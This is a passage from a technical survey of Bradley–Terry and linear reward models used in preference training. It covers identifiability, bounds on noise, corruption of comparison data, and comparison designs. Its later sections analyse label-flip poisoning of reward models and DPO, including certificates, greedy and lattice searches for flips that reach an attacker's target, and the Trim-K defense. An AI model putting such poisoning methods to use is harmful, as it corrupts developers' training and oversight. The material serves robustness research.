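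If Ford's condition holds, so that the graph model has a finite fit, the feature model has one too, as long as the data determine its weights. This is because every list of scores that are not all equal then conflicts with at least one result, including any such list of the form Xv. The feature model can also have a finite fit when Ford's condition fails, as in the politeness example.

In typical reward-model data, Ford's condition always fails, so whether the estimate is finite depends on the feature version of the condition. That version can easily fail when a feature is rare. If only three comparisons involve a feature, and the response that has it wins each with probability 3/4, there is a 44% chance that it wins all three or loses all three. The feature's estimated weight is then infinite, whatever happens in the other comparisons.

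Many features can also separate the labels by chance. Cover showed in 1965 that if N feature differences in d dimensions are in general position and the labels are coin flips, the probability of separation is exactly one half at N = 2d. For 4,096 features, that is 8,192 comparisons. Avoiding separation takes more comparisons if the labels carry real information.

For a fixed set of comparisons, Li and Xu prove that a finite fit exists with high probability if N is at least of order

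B³ · μ · d^(3/2),

times a power of a logarithm. Here B is the odds in the most lopsided contest and μ is the largest leverage divided by the average. With perfectly even leverage (μ = 1) and 4,096 features, d^(3/2) is 262,144, already more than the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller dataset may well have a finite fit.

Developers can always get finite weights by adding a penalty, restricting θ to a bounded set or stopping training early. But as Li and Xu point out, the size of the estimate along a separating direction then depends mainly on the strength of the penalty. The labels determine only the sign of the weight in that direction.

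### The counterpart of the minimum cut

The smallest cut in a graph is the fewest comparisons whose removal disconnects it. In the feature model, a comparison with feature difference z covers a direction v if z·v is not zero, and the counterpart of the smallest cut is the fewest comparisons whose removal leaves some direction uncovered. With one-hot features, a direction is a list of item scores, not all equal, and the two numbers agree. Leaving such a list uncovered requires removing every comparison between the top-scoring items and the rest, which disconnects the graph. Efficient algorithms find the smallest cut in a graph, but the feature version amounts to finding the sparsest nonzero vector in a subspace, which is NP-hard in general.

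This number determines how many false reports can be corrected in an idealized setting. Suppose each comparison yields the exact margin θ·z, and an attacker replaces up to K of these reports with arbitrary numbers. One can recover θ whatever the attacker does if and only if each direction has more than 2K comparisons that cover it.

To prove the rule, suppose θ and θ + v both fit the reports with at most K corruptions each. The two candidates predict different numbers in every comparison that covers v, so each such report must be corrupted under at least one of them. Hence at most 2K comparisons cover v. Conversely, if 2K or fewer comparisons cover v, the attacker can alter half of them to match θ + v, and no one can tell from the reports which half is honest. If only five comparisons measure the weight on citations, two false reports leave three that agree, while three false reports can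 agree with each other and outnumber the two honest ones. For one-hot features, the rule is a version of Agarwal and colleagues' condition that honest pairs must outnumber corrupted ones in every cut.

Binary labels obey no such rule. The model gives every possible set of labels a positive probability under every θ, so no finite set of labels singles out θ, even if all of them are honest. A false label looks like an ordinary upset, so it doesn't contradict the honest labels the way a false numerical report would. When the odds are three to one, a quarter of the results are upsets. Even if the better response always won, the labels wouldn't determine θ, because doubling θ would leave every label unchanged.

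Repeating comparisons helps because, with unlimited honest labels for a pair of responses, the log-odds of the win rate equals the margin, and the 2K rule applies again. But K then counts the pairs for which the attacker can rewrite every label. An attacker who flips a small share of the labels for every pair corrupts all the win rates, leaving no majority of uncorrupted win rates to correct them.

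Counting is also misleading when features are dense, as a language model's are. If the feature differences are in general position, a hyperplane through the origin contains at most d − 1 of them, so each direction is covered by at least N − d + 1 comparisons. With 160,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, that is 155,905 comparisons, and the rule would allow 77,952 corruptions, almost half the data. But most of those comparisons may cover the direction only very slightly, and even a little noise would outweigh their contribution. This problem does not arise for a group of items in a graph, because a comparison either crosses the group's boundary or does not.

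A more realistic test weights each comparison by |z·v|. Suppose we estimate θ by minimizing the sum of absolute errors, |report − θ·z|. Moving the estimate away from the true θ by v raises the error of an honest report by |z·v| and lowers that of a corrupted report by at most |z·v|. The method therefore recovers the true θ if, in every direction v, corrupted comparisons contribute less than half of the total |z·v|. A few corrupted comparisons with large feature differences can violate this condition even when honest comparisons far outnumber them.

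### Two prompts at an angle

Degrees of coverage are easiest to see with two prompts and one comparison at each. Let both feature differences have length 1, with an angle t between them:

z₁ = (1, 0) and z₂ = (cos t, sin t).

The graph is two separate edges for every t, but the eigenvalues of Σ are 1 + cos t and 1 − cos t. The larger eigenvalue corresponds to the direction halfway between the two differences, and the smaller to the perpendicular direction.

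The table gives the variance factor zᵀΣ⁻¹z for the margin of a third prompt that nobody has judged, first when z is a unit difference halfway between z₁ and z₂, and then when it is a unit difference perpendicular to z₁.

| Angle t | Eigenvalues of Σ | Factor, halfway | Factor, perpendicular to z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 30° | 1.87 and 0.13 | 0.54 | 7 |
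| 10° | 1.98 and 0.015 | 0.50 | 65 |
| 0° | 2 and 0 | 0.50 | undetermined |

As the prompts become more alike, they increasingly act as two measurements of the same thing, and the variance of the halfway margin falls by half. The perpendicular margin suffers, because one can estimate it only by subtraction. If m₁ and m₂ are the margins at the two prompts, the perpendicular margin is

(m₂ − m₁ cos t) / sin t.

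At 10° this is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, divided by 0.17. Its variance factor is (1 + cos² t)/sin² t, which gives the last column.

The effect is large even with a fair amount of data. If annotators judge each pair 100 times and the contests are even, the standard error of the perpendicular margin is 0.20 at 90° and 1.62 at 10°. A developer who adds prompts that resemble existing ones therefore gains precision in directions where the data were already good. The eigenvalues sum to 2 at every angle, because their sum equals the sum of the squared lengths of the differences, so similarity only shifts information from one direction to another.

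Whether a label at one prompt changes the fitted margin at the other depends on the penalty. Without a penalty, two weights can match two margins exactly at any angle above zero, so each comparison has leverage 1 and the prompts do not influence each other. Now suppose we fit numerical margins by least squares with a penalty that adds 0.1 to each eigenvalue. At 90°, the fitted margin at the first prompt is 0.91 times its own reported margin and does not depend on the second. At 10°, it is 0.54 times its own reported margin plus 0.41 times the other's. At that angle, the penalty also shrinks the component of θ in the weak direction to 13% of its true size, so the model's predictions in that direction come mostly from the penalty.

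### Ranking models that combine items and features

Statisticians have added features to the Bradley–Terry model in several ways, and only some of them free it from the graph.

Saha and Rajkumar's model, like a linear reward model, has no separate score for each item. Saha and Rajkumar use a second graph to link items with related features. In any largest set of unlinked items, the feature vectors are linearly independent, and every other item's features are linear combinations of them. The size of this set acts as the dimension of the problem. If the items form r groups, each fully linked, about r log r random pairs are enough, however many items there are. In simulations with ten groups, the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy stayed almost constant as the number of items grew from 20 to 500.

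Their paper also points out that scores may be recoverable when the comparison graph is disconnected. But its test for whether exact win probabilities determine the scores is too lenient. The test checks whether each independent item can be matched with a different comparison that involves it. Suppose there are four groups of items, with identical features inside each group. Two comparisons link groups 1 and 2, and two others link groups 3 and 4. The matching exists, but the comparisons don't determine how the scores of groups 1 and 2 relate to those of groups 3 and 4. Σ has rank 2, and fixing the relative scores of four groups requires rank 3.

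*Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2022) presents the covariate-assisted ranking model, CARE, which keeps a free score for each item and adds a feature term, so that item i scores aᵢ + β·xᵢ. Many combinations of a and β give the same totals. To pick one, CARE constrains the free scores to sum to zero and to be orthogonal to every feature, so that they represent what the features cannot explain.

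Dong and colleagues prove that the best fit of CARE has the same likelihood as a classical Bradley–Terry fit. The features divide each score into an explained part and a remainder without changing any fitted margin. CARE therefore still needs a connected graph and would fail on HH-RLHF just as the classical model does. Fan and colleagues bound the largest error in the total scores by the classical rate times √(d + 1), where d is the number of features. For margins, the factor √(d + 1) must be an artifact of the proof, because the two models produce identical margins.

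Features that change from one comparison to the next can improve the fit of a model with free item scores, which is why Fang and colleagues stress the value of these dynamic covariates. Home advantage is the standard example. Dong and colleagues show that the data can determine both the item scores and the feature weights only if the graph is connected, the feature differences have full rank, and no combination of the feature differences matches a set of score gaps. If A is at home to B and C, and B and C meet on neutral ground, home advantage is indistinguishable from A being a better team. If instead A is at home to B, B to C, and C to A, each team has the advantage once, and no set of scores can produce that pattern.

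*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) requires the features to keep a fixed proportion of their information after one removes everything that item scores could explain. If the remainder is close to zero, the estimated feature weights become unstable, which is almost as bad as having no remainder at all. The two prompts at 10° had the same problem, with the first prompt in place of the item scores.

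Bower and Balzano's model of salient features changes z by setting some of its entries to zero. They assume that people who compare two items look only at the features that stand out, for instance the few on which the items differ most, so the model keeps only those entries. A single list of weights can then produce preferences that a fixed score per item cannot. In a survey they cite on the compactness of electoral districts, district A beat B in every comparison and B beat C in 67%, but A beat C in only 70%. A Bradley–Terry model would put A's chance against C above its chance against B.

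The weights are determined if and only if the shortened differences z span the feature space. If people use only one feature per comparison, the smallest eigenvalue of the average zzᵀ is limited by the share of pairs in which they use the least noticeable feature. That feature's weight can be poorly determined even if the feature varies widely across items. In this model, Σ is still the sum of zzᵀ, but it no longer equals XᵀLX because the entries of z that are kept depend on the pair.

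## Does the spectral gap still limit what noise and flipped labels can do?

For a fixed list of n items, a large spectral gap λ₂ guarantees that the total squared error of the scores is at most of order n/λ₂ and that moving any group of items as a block takes many flipped labels. In the feature model, the natural replacement for λ₂ is the smallest eigenvalue of the design covariance, λmin(Σ). It limits the effects of both noise and flipped labels, but another quantity usually gives a much better answer for any particular margin.

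### Noise

Zhu and colleagues extended the first guarantee to a linear reward with d features and N comparisons. They assume that features and weights have bounded length, and they fit only weights within that bound, which keeps the fit finite. Let γ be the smallest value of p(1−p) that the bounds allow, θ* the true weights, and Δ the fitted weights minus the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

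ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / γ²,

where C is a constant. This version is for data that determine all the weights. For other data, the bound adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, at the cost of an extra term on the right.

The left side is the sum of the squared errors in the training margins, so the average squared error per margin is of order d/N. This bound doesn't involve the eigenvalues of Σ. Shah and colleagues' bound for pairs already in the data has the same form, with n in place of d.

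A short version of the proof shows why the bound doesn't depend on the eigenvalues. The loss has curvature of at least γΣ, so at the fitted weights it exceeds its tangent at θ* by at least (γ/2)ΔᵀΣΔ. The fit has a loss no higher than that of θ*, so this excess is at most −g·Δ, where g is the gradient at θ*. This gradient is pure noise, because each comparison contributes its z times the gap between the outcome and its probability. The expected value of gᵀΣ⁻¹g is the sum of p(1−p)·zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which is at most d/4 because the values of zᵀΣ⁻¹z add up to d. Together, these steps bound ΔᵀΣΔ by roughly d/γ².

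The eigenvalues return when the margin of interest is not in the data. For a pair of responses with feature difference w, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|w·Δ| ≤ √(ΔᵀΣΔ) · √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w).

Zhu and colleagues bound the first factor, and the second is the square root of the quantity that replaced effective resistance. If w has length 1, the second factor is at most 1/√λmin(Σ), and it reaches that value when w is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λmin(Σ). For a given γ, the total squared error of the weights is therefore at most of order d/λmin(Σ), which matches n/λ₂ on a graph.

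This bound is very loose as an estimate of the error in a single margin. The large-sample standard error for even contests is 2√(wᵀΣ⁻¹w), and the bound replaces the 2 with a constant times √d/γ. The factor √d, which is 64 with 4,096 features, appears because the bound covers every direction at once. If the bounds on the weights and features allow margins as large as 4, then 1/γ is about 57.

When comparisons come from rankings, counting pairs overstates the sample size. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs and trained on them as if they were separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for this method, but its sample size is the number of rankings. A thousand rankings of nine responses yield 36,000 pairs, but the sample size in the bound is 1,000. Fitting the probability of each whole ranking directly gives estimates with smaller variance in large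 samples than fitting the pairs.

### Choosing the response with the highest predicted reward

A small average error does not guarantee good decisions. Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four possible responses, choosing the response with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best response by at least 0.1 on average. This holds for every sample size above one, so collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the shortfall.

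This can happen with only three responses. Suppose A beats B and C with probability 3/4 each, and the data contain N − 1 comparisons of A with B and one of A with C. With probability 1/4, C wins its comparison. Its fitted score then rises as far as the bound on the weights allows, and the greedy rule picks C, whose true score is log 3 ≈ 1.10 below A's. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27 however large N is. The average squared error over the training margins still shrinks towards zero as N grows, because only one of the N comparisons involves C.

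The remedy in the same paper, pessimistic maximum likelihood, ranks responses by the lower end of a confidence interval. It subtracts from each response's predicted reward a penalty proportional to √((φ − b)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ − b)), where φ is the response's feature vector and b is a baseline. The baseline matters because comparisons determine only differences in reward. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the first feature. The penalty would then be infinite for both if b were zero, but it is finite if b is either response's feature vector. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

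If A is the baseline in the three-response example, its reward and penalty are both zero. Whenever the confidence intervals contain the true margins, the lower end of C's interval is below its true margin of −1.10, and the rule picks A.

For the general case, the shortfall of the pessimistic rule is at most of order

√(d + log(1/δ)) · √((φ* − b)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ* − b)) / γ,

where φ* is the average feature vector of the best responses. The weakest direction of Σ does no harm here unless the best responses differ from the baseline along it. Zhu and colleagues also show that, for problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

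For neural reward models, this penalty is hard to compute exactly. Zhu and colleagues see their result as justifying InstructGPT's practice of penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point. InstructGPT's penalty is a cruder safeguard, because a response can be typical of the original model and still differ from its alternatives in ways the annotators never compared.

### How far K flips can move a margin

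Flipping a label shifts the gradient of the loss by z, the winner's features minus the loser's. For direct preference optimization (DPO), Yang and colleagues derive a shift of βz, where β controls how closely the trained model stays to its starting point. Because the shifts don't depend on θ, they add up. Flipping K labels adds the linear term θ·(z₁ + … + z_K) to the loss and leaves its curvature unchanged at every θ.

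The fit responds as it does on a graph: to first order, each flip moves θ by −H⁻¹z and the margin along w by

−wᵀH⁻¹z.

The minus sign means that reversing a result lowers the margins that it used to support.

Call wᵀH⁻¹z the influence of a comparison on the margin along w. Since H is the sum of p(1−p)zzᵀ, the squared influences satisfy

Σ p(1−p)·(wᵀH⁻¹z)² = wᵀH⁻¹HH⁻¹w = wᵀH⁻¹w.

The right side is the variance of the margin. A precisely estimated margin thus leaves little influence for the comparisons to share. Let v be the smallest p(1−p) in the data. The squared influences then add up to at most wᵀH⁻¹w/v, and the sum of any K of the influences is at most √K times the square root of that total. To first order, K flips can move the margin by at most

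√(K · wᵀH⁻¹w / v).

For even contests, v is 1/4, and K flips can move a margin by at most 2√K standard errors. One flip can therefore move it by at most two standard errors, and erasing a lead of ten standard errors takes at least 25 flips. The limit that holds for every margin whose w has length 1 is √(K/(v·λmin(H))), so the smallest eigenvalue of H again takes the place of the spectral gap.

The limit can be loose, as the politeness example shows. The polite response won 300 of 400 comparisons, so the standard error of the margin is 0.115 and the limit for 40 flips is 1.69. To first order, each flip moves the margin by 0.013, so 40 flips move it by 0.53. The limit is about three times as large because all 400 comparisons have the same influence, and it would be exact only if the flipped comparisons carried all the information about the margin.

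The true effect of 40 flips depends on their direction. Flipping 40 of the polite response's wins lowers the margin by 0.48, while flipping 40 of its losses raises it by 0.64, because p(1−p) shrinks as the contest becomes more lopsided. Flipping all 100 losses makes the margin infinite, although the first-order limit is 2.67. So the limit is reliable for small shifts but does not rule out separation.

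If the attacker always flips a fixed share of the labels as the dataset grows, wᵀH⁻¹w shrinks like 1/N while K grows like N, so the limit stays the same.

For a single margin, a developer can replace the limit with a sharper estimate. The largest first-order shift that flipping K labels can cause in a given direction is the sum of the K largest influences among comparisons whose current labels oppose that shift. To find all the influences, the developer computes the vector H⁻¹w once and takes its inner product with each z.

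### Certificates against a chosen target

Controlling every weight at once is harder for an attacker, because the K shifts must then add up to a particular vector. Yang and colleagues study this case. Let g† be the gradient of the loss on honest data at the attacker's target weights, which measures how strongly the honest labels pull the fit away from the target. To make the target the new optimum, the attacker needs flips whose shifts sum to −g†. The attack counts as successful if the sum is within a tolerance ε of −g†.

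They prove that no attack with K flips can succeed if either of these conditions holds:

‖g†‖ − ε > √K · ‖V‖,

(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B² · (K + μK(K − 1)), with ‖g†‖ > ε.

V is the matrix whose columns are the possible shifts, B is the length of the longest one, and μ is the coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two feature differences.

In both conditions, the left side measures the total shift that the flips must supply. The spectral norm ‖V‖ is the length of the longest vector that V can produce from a coefficient vector of length 1. Choosing K flips sets K coefficients to 1 and the rest to 0, which gives a coefficient vector of length √K, so the flips can supply a shift of at most √K·‖V‖. The second condition comes from expanding the squared length of a sum of K vectors. The K squared lengths are at most B² each, and the K(K − 1) inner products between different vectors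 are at most μB² each.

Under the second condition, the greatest possible shift from ten flips of length 1 is 3.2 if all the differences are perpendicular and 10 if they are parallel. Yang and colleagues measured coherence on two sets of 401 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset drawn from Reddit. Coherence was 0.807 for the random set and 0.263 for the one selected to have low coherence, so the greatest possible shifts are 9.1 and 5.8.

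Since VVᵀ = β²Σ, the spectral norm of V is β√λmax(Σ), which depends on the largest eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue enters the certificates only through g†. Near the honest fit, g† is approximately H times the displacement of the weights, so it is small when the displacement is in a weak direction. The honest labels then provide little resistance to the displacement, and the certificates rarely apply.

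For even contests with β = 1 and no tolerance, the spectral certificate limits how far the weights can move in the weakest direction to about 4√(K·λmax(Σ))/λmin(Σ). The first-order limit derived above, 4√(K/λmin(Σ)), is smaller by a factor of √(λmax(Σ)/λmin(Σ)), which is 11 for the two prompts at an angle of 10°. The certificates have the advantage of needing no first-order approximation once g† is known.

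Coherence is a poor replacement for connectivity. On a graph, two comparisons that share one item have a cosine similarity of 1/2, and two comparisons of the same pair have a similarity of 1. A graph without repeated comparisons therefore usually has a coherence of 1/2, whether or not it has a bottleneck. The one-hot graph of HH-RLHF has 160,000 separate edges and a coherence of zero, the best possible value, yet a single label decides each margin. Low coherence prevents labels from reinforcing one another, whether they are flipped or not. Coherence is also a maximum over all pairs of comparisons, so two nearly identical comparisons in a large text dataset are enough to push it close to 1.

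Finding the fewest flips that reach a given target is NP-hard in general, so Yang and colleagues propose two approximate searches, one based on lattice reduction and one greedy.

They tested these searches on Stanford Human Preferences, using 768 features from a frozen language model. In one test they took 50 comparisons, flipped the labels of seven chosen at random, and used the resulting labels as the target, so a successful attack was guaranteed to exist. Both searches found exactly those seven flips. Retraining on the flipped labels changed the model's policy (its probabilities for the responses) by 0.224, measured as the sum of absolute differences from the policy trained on clean labels.

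The test therefore shows that flipping 14% of the labels can matter and that the searches can recover planted flips. It doesn't show how often an attacker with a harmful target could find flips that reach it. Its training set is also far from normal, because 50 comparisons determine at most 50 of the 768 directions. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero, and only a penalty or early stopping determines the weights in the remaining directions.

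In the larger test, with 401 comparisons and ten planted flips, the greedy search recovered more of the flips from the low-coherence set. So low coherence limits the combined effect of flips but makes the effective ones easier to identify. When the search picked some wrong comparisons, the trained policy changed only modestly, so an attacker does not need to find one particular set of flips.

### A defense based on length

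Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) also propose a defense, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It uses the fact that flipping a label shifts the gradient by a vector of length β‖z‖. A developer can compute this length before training, and it's the same whether or not someone has flipped the label. Trim-K discards the K comparisons with the longest feature differences. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but reduces their weight, most of all for the longest. Neither method tries to identify which labels are false. K should be at least the number of flips the developer expects.

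Their main theorem compares training on attacked, trimmed data with ordinary training on the full clean data. At every step of gradient descent, the distance between the two sets of weights is at most

(trimming bias + surviving attack) / (β² · c · λmin).

The trimming bias is how much discarding clean data changes the average gradient. The surviving attack is at most Kβℓ/(N − K), where ℓ is the length of the longest remaining difference. In the denominator of the theorem's bound, c is the smallest p(1−p) during training, and λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the average zzᵀ over the remaining comparisons. The theorem assumes that training stays within a bounded region, which keeps c above zero.

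The denominator is small when there are many features. If feature vectors have length at most 1, as in the paper, feature differences have length at most 2. The d eigenvalues of the average zzᵀ then sum to at most 4, so the smallest is at most 4/d. Since c is at most 1/4, the denominator is at most β²/d. With β = 1, the bound multiplies the gradient bias by at least d, the number of features.

The main experiment had 384 features and flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels. The paper's simplest bound on the trimming bias is 4βK/N, or 1.2 here, which allows the weights to move by more than 460. With Trim-K, the weights moved by 8 under one attack and 32 under another.

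The theorem also does not show that trimming helps. Without a defense, K flips shift the average gradient by at most the summed length of the K largest single-flip shifts, divided by N. The paper's explicit bound on the trimming bias contains that same term plus another, and the effect of any flips that survive trimming is added to that. Trimming can improve the guarantee only if the discarded comparisons pull the fit in nearly the same direction as the rest. Yang and colleagues caution that the theorem doesn't rank methods.

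Their experiments on Stanford Human Preferences compare three ways of choosing the 48,000 labels to flip: at random, longest differences first, or with the greedy search aimed at a target opposite to the clean solution. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean policy and the trained one, averaged over 5,000 new prompts with 100 candidate responses each. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. The penalty is quadratic and pulls the weights towards their starting point.

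| Training method | Random flips | Longest differences | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K works very well when the attacker flips exactly the comparisons it discards. The remaining penalty of 0.018 comes from the lost data, and trimming the same 30% of an untouched dataset carries the same penalty. For Soft-Trim-K, the penalty on clean data is 0.007.

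Against targeted flips, trimming alone did worse than no defense, and most of the protection came from the penalty. This fits the eigenvalue account, since the penalty adds the same constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian and so makes the greatest difference in the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. It also biases the weights most in those directions. On clean data, the penalty alone moved the policy by 0.069, a larger shift than 48,000 random flips caused without the penalty.

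Two existing methods designed for shifts in the data distribution did slightly better against the targeted attack, with divergences of 0.103 and 0.107. A correction designed for random label noise had the lowest divergence under random flips, 0.010, but the highest under targeted ones, 1.079.

A second experiment repeated the targeted attack on three datasets with 6,000 comparisons each. It measured the divergence over only two candidate responses per prompt, so its numbers are not comparable with those above.

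| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

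With 5% of the labels flipped, the penalty did more damage than the attack. With 30% flipped, it reduced the damage by 40% to 61%, and adding Trim-K lowered the divergence by at most another 0.004.

Yang and colleagues also fixed the attack at 20% of the labels and varied the K that the defender assumes. Without the penalty, Trim-K did best with K = 0 (no trimming) in eight of nine runs. With the penalty, it did best with the largest K tested, 32%, in eight of nine runs. They chose K by comparing each result with the clean policy, which a real defender would not have.

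### Is length a good stand-in for leverage?

To first order, flipping a label moves the weights by H⁻¹z. Only H⁻¹ contains information about how well the other comparisons cover the direction of z, so leverage, p(1−p)·zᵀH⁻¹z, accounts for this coverage and the length of z does not.

In the graph case, features are one-hot and every comparison has length √2, so ranking comparisons by length is arbitrary. Length therefore cannot identify the bottleneck in the clustered design of ten items, but leverage can, since it is 0.10 for comparisons between E and F and 0.04 for all others.

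With general features, the length of z can also be a poor guide to a comparison's leverage. Suppose 1,000 comparisons have z = (3, 0) and two have z = (0, 1). If the contests are even, each comparison in the first group has leverage 0.001 and each in the second has leverage 0.5, but Trim-K would start with the first group. If the two rare comparisons had z = (0, 4) instead, their leverage would still be 0.5, but Trim-K with K = 2 would discard both and leave the weight on the second feature undetermined.

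Neither paper by Yang and colleagues computes leverages, but the defense paper reports how well the length of the feature difference z predicts which labels the targeted attack flips. Of the 48,000 flipped comparisons, 42% were among the 48,000 with the longest z. The attack favored long comparisons only slightly, since those 48,000 make up 38% of the 124,744 comparisons with a nonzero z. The greedy search gives the other 35,256 comparisons in the dataset a score of zero and passes over them. Their z is probably zero because a long prompt filled the 256 tokens that the feature extractor reads and cut off both responses. The search ranks comparisons by the direction of z, after dividing out its length.

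Length is still somewhat useful for limiting damage. Trim-K removed 42% of the flips, and these accounted for 59% of the total length of the flipped comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared Trim-K with randomly discarding the same number of comparisons from those with a nonzero difference, using the penalty in both cases. Under the targeted attack, discarding by length gave a divergence 0.009 lower than random discarding and did better in all ten trials. Its divergence was 0.004 higher under random flips and 0.009 higher on clean data.

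Flipping a comparison's label moves that pair's own margin more than any other, relative to its standard error. The shift is √(h/(p(1−p))) standard errors, where h is the comparison's leverage. For even contests this is 2√h, so a flip at HH-RLHF's average leverage of 0.026 can move no margin by more than about a third of a standard error, while a flip at leverage 1 can move one by two standard errors.

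High leverage is a reason to check a comparison's label or collect more comparisons like it. Discarding the comparison would be a mistake, because the margins it informs would become noisier and easier to shift.

### The weakest direction or the margin in question

The smallest eigenvalue plays the same formal role as the spectral gap. It limits noise and the first-order effect of flipped labels, and it appears in the denominator of the stability bound. The difference is that the spectral gap of a graph can be large. Spreading the ten-item example's 210 comparisons evenly makes all nine nonzero Laplacian eigenvalues equal to 46.7, so no direction is weaker than another.

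A language model's features are not balanced in this way. Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional manifold, which leaves many directions with hardly any variation. Suppose we have 160,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, the feature differences have an average squared length of 1, and the k-th largest eigenvalue of Σ is proportional to 1/k². The smallest eigenvalue is then 0.006. If the contests are even, the estimated margin for a feature difference of length 1 in that direction has a standard error of 26, and the limit on the effect of one flipped label on that margin is 53.

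We can infer almost nothing about ordinary pairs from these numbers. Over the training comparisons, zᵀΣ⁻¹z averages d/N = 0.026 whatever the eigenvalues are. A typical margin therefore has a standard error of 0.32, and the limit for one flip is 0.64. Using the smallest eigenvalue overstates the problem by a factor of about 80, because hardly any pair of responses differs mainly in the weakest direction.

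The directional quantity wᵀH⁻¹w is therefore a more useful replacement for the spectral gap. It gives the noise in a chosen margin and, multiplied by K/v, the square of the first-order limit on how far K flipped labels can move that margin. It is also practical to compute because H has one row per feature, regardless of the number of comparisons. If training includes a quadratic penalty, adding its constant to the diagonal of H gives a limit on the effect of flips that still holds, but this limit doesn't include the bias from the penalty itself.

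The worst case still matters when a developer trains a language model against the learned reward. Such training favors responses whose reward the reward model overestimates, as the greedy rule did with C, and large overestimates are most likely where wᵀH⁻¹w is large. But only responses the language model can produce matter here, and the maximum of wᵀH⁻¹w over them may be far below 1/λmin(H), its maximum over all vectors of length 1.

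## Do star-shaped and other comparison designs behave the same way with features?

Developers can often choose which comparisons to collect. One cheap option is a star-shaped design, which compares every item with one reference item, the hub. In the language-model benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, for example, a judge model compares each competitor's answers with those of one fixed model.

### The star on a graph

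In a star with n items, the hub is compared m times with each of the other items, the leaves. The resistance between the hub and a leaf is 1/m. Any route between two leaves runs through the hub, so their resistance is 2/m. A complete design, which spreads the same m(n − 1) comparisons evenly over all pairs, gives every pair a resistance of 1/m. The star therefore estimates the difference between the hub and a leaf as precisely as the complete design does, but doubles the variance of the estimated difference between two leaves. With ten items and 210 comparisons, the standard error of the difference between two leaves is 0.59 in the star and 0.41 in the complete design.

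A star has no cycles, so the fitted margin between a leaf and the hub is the log-odds of their record. Suppose m = 20 and every record is 10–10. Flipping one of the hub's wins over leaf A makes that record 11–9 in A's favor and raises A by 0.20 against the hub and every other leaf. The other leaves' margins against the hub and one another don't change.

The damage is local, but each leaf's score depends on only its own 20 labels, so after ten flips leaf A has won every comparison and its score is infinite. In a complete design, where ten items share the same 180 comparisons evenly, A would take part in 36 of them, and the same attack would need 18 flips. The hub is much safer in the star because it takes part in all 180 comparisons, so moving it against all the leaves at once takes five times as many flips as in the complete design.

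### Why the leanest optimal designs are paths

A star, like any other tree, connects n items using only n − 1 pairs. Statisticians often rank such designs by D-optimality, under which the best design maximizes the determinant of the information matrix and so minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the scores.

Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, use a theorem of Kirchhoff to write this determinant as a sum over the graph's spanning trees, the minimal sets of pairs that connect all the items. Each tree contributes the product of its edges' weights, where an edge's weight is its number of comparisons times p(1−p). With ten items, a star has one spanning tree and the complete graph has 100 million. If every contest is even (p = 1/2) and both designs use the same total number of comparisons, the complete design's determinant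 is 51 times as large as the star's.

When all contests are even, every tree with m comparisons per edge has the same determinant, so D-optimality cannot distinguish a star from a path, which compares the items in a chain. Average resistance can distinguish them. For ten items, it is 1.8/m in the star and 3.7/m in the path. However, Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) proved in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* that if a D-optimal design uses only n − 1 pairs, it must be a path.

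The reason is that trees are optimal only when scores are far apart. Write λᵢⱼ for p(1−p) in a contest between i and j. By a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, a tree with equally many comparisons on each edge is D-optimal if and only if every pair that it leaves out satisfies

λᵢⱼ · (sum of 1/λ over the edges between i and j) ≤ 1.

Suppose i and j are both partners of item k. The condition then forces λᵢⱼ to be smaller than both λᵢₖ and λₖⱼ. A smaller λ means a more lopsided contest, so the score gap between i and j must exceed the other two gaps, which puts k strictly between i and j. If k had three partners, it would have to lie between every two of them. That is impossible, because at least two of the three must be on the same side of k or level with it. So no item has more than two partners, and the tree is a path that runs through the items in order of their scores. (Kahle and colleagues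 reach the result by induction, after ruling out the four-item star with computer algebra.)

For equally spaced scores, the condition holds once neighboring items are at least 1.06 apart, which means the better one wins at least 74% of the time. When all scores are equal, the best design compares every pair equally often. Kahle and colleagues show how the optimal design for four items changes as their scores spread out in fixed proportions. It drops one pair after another and becomes a path when the best and worst items are about 3.6 apart. As the spread grows without bound, the number of comparisons the complete design needs approaches twice what the path needs for the same precision.

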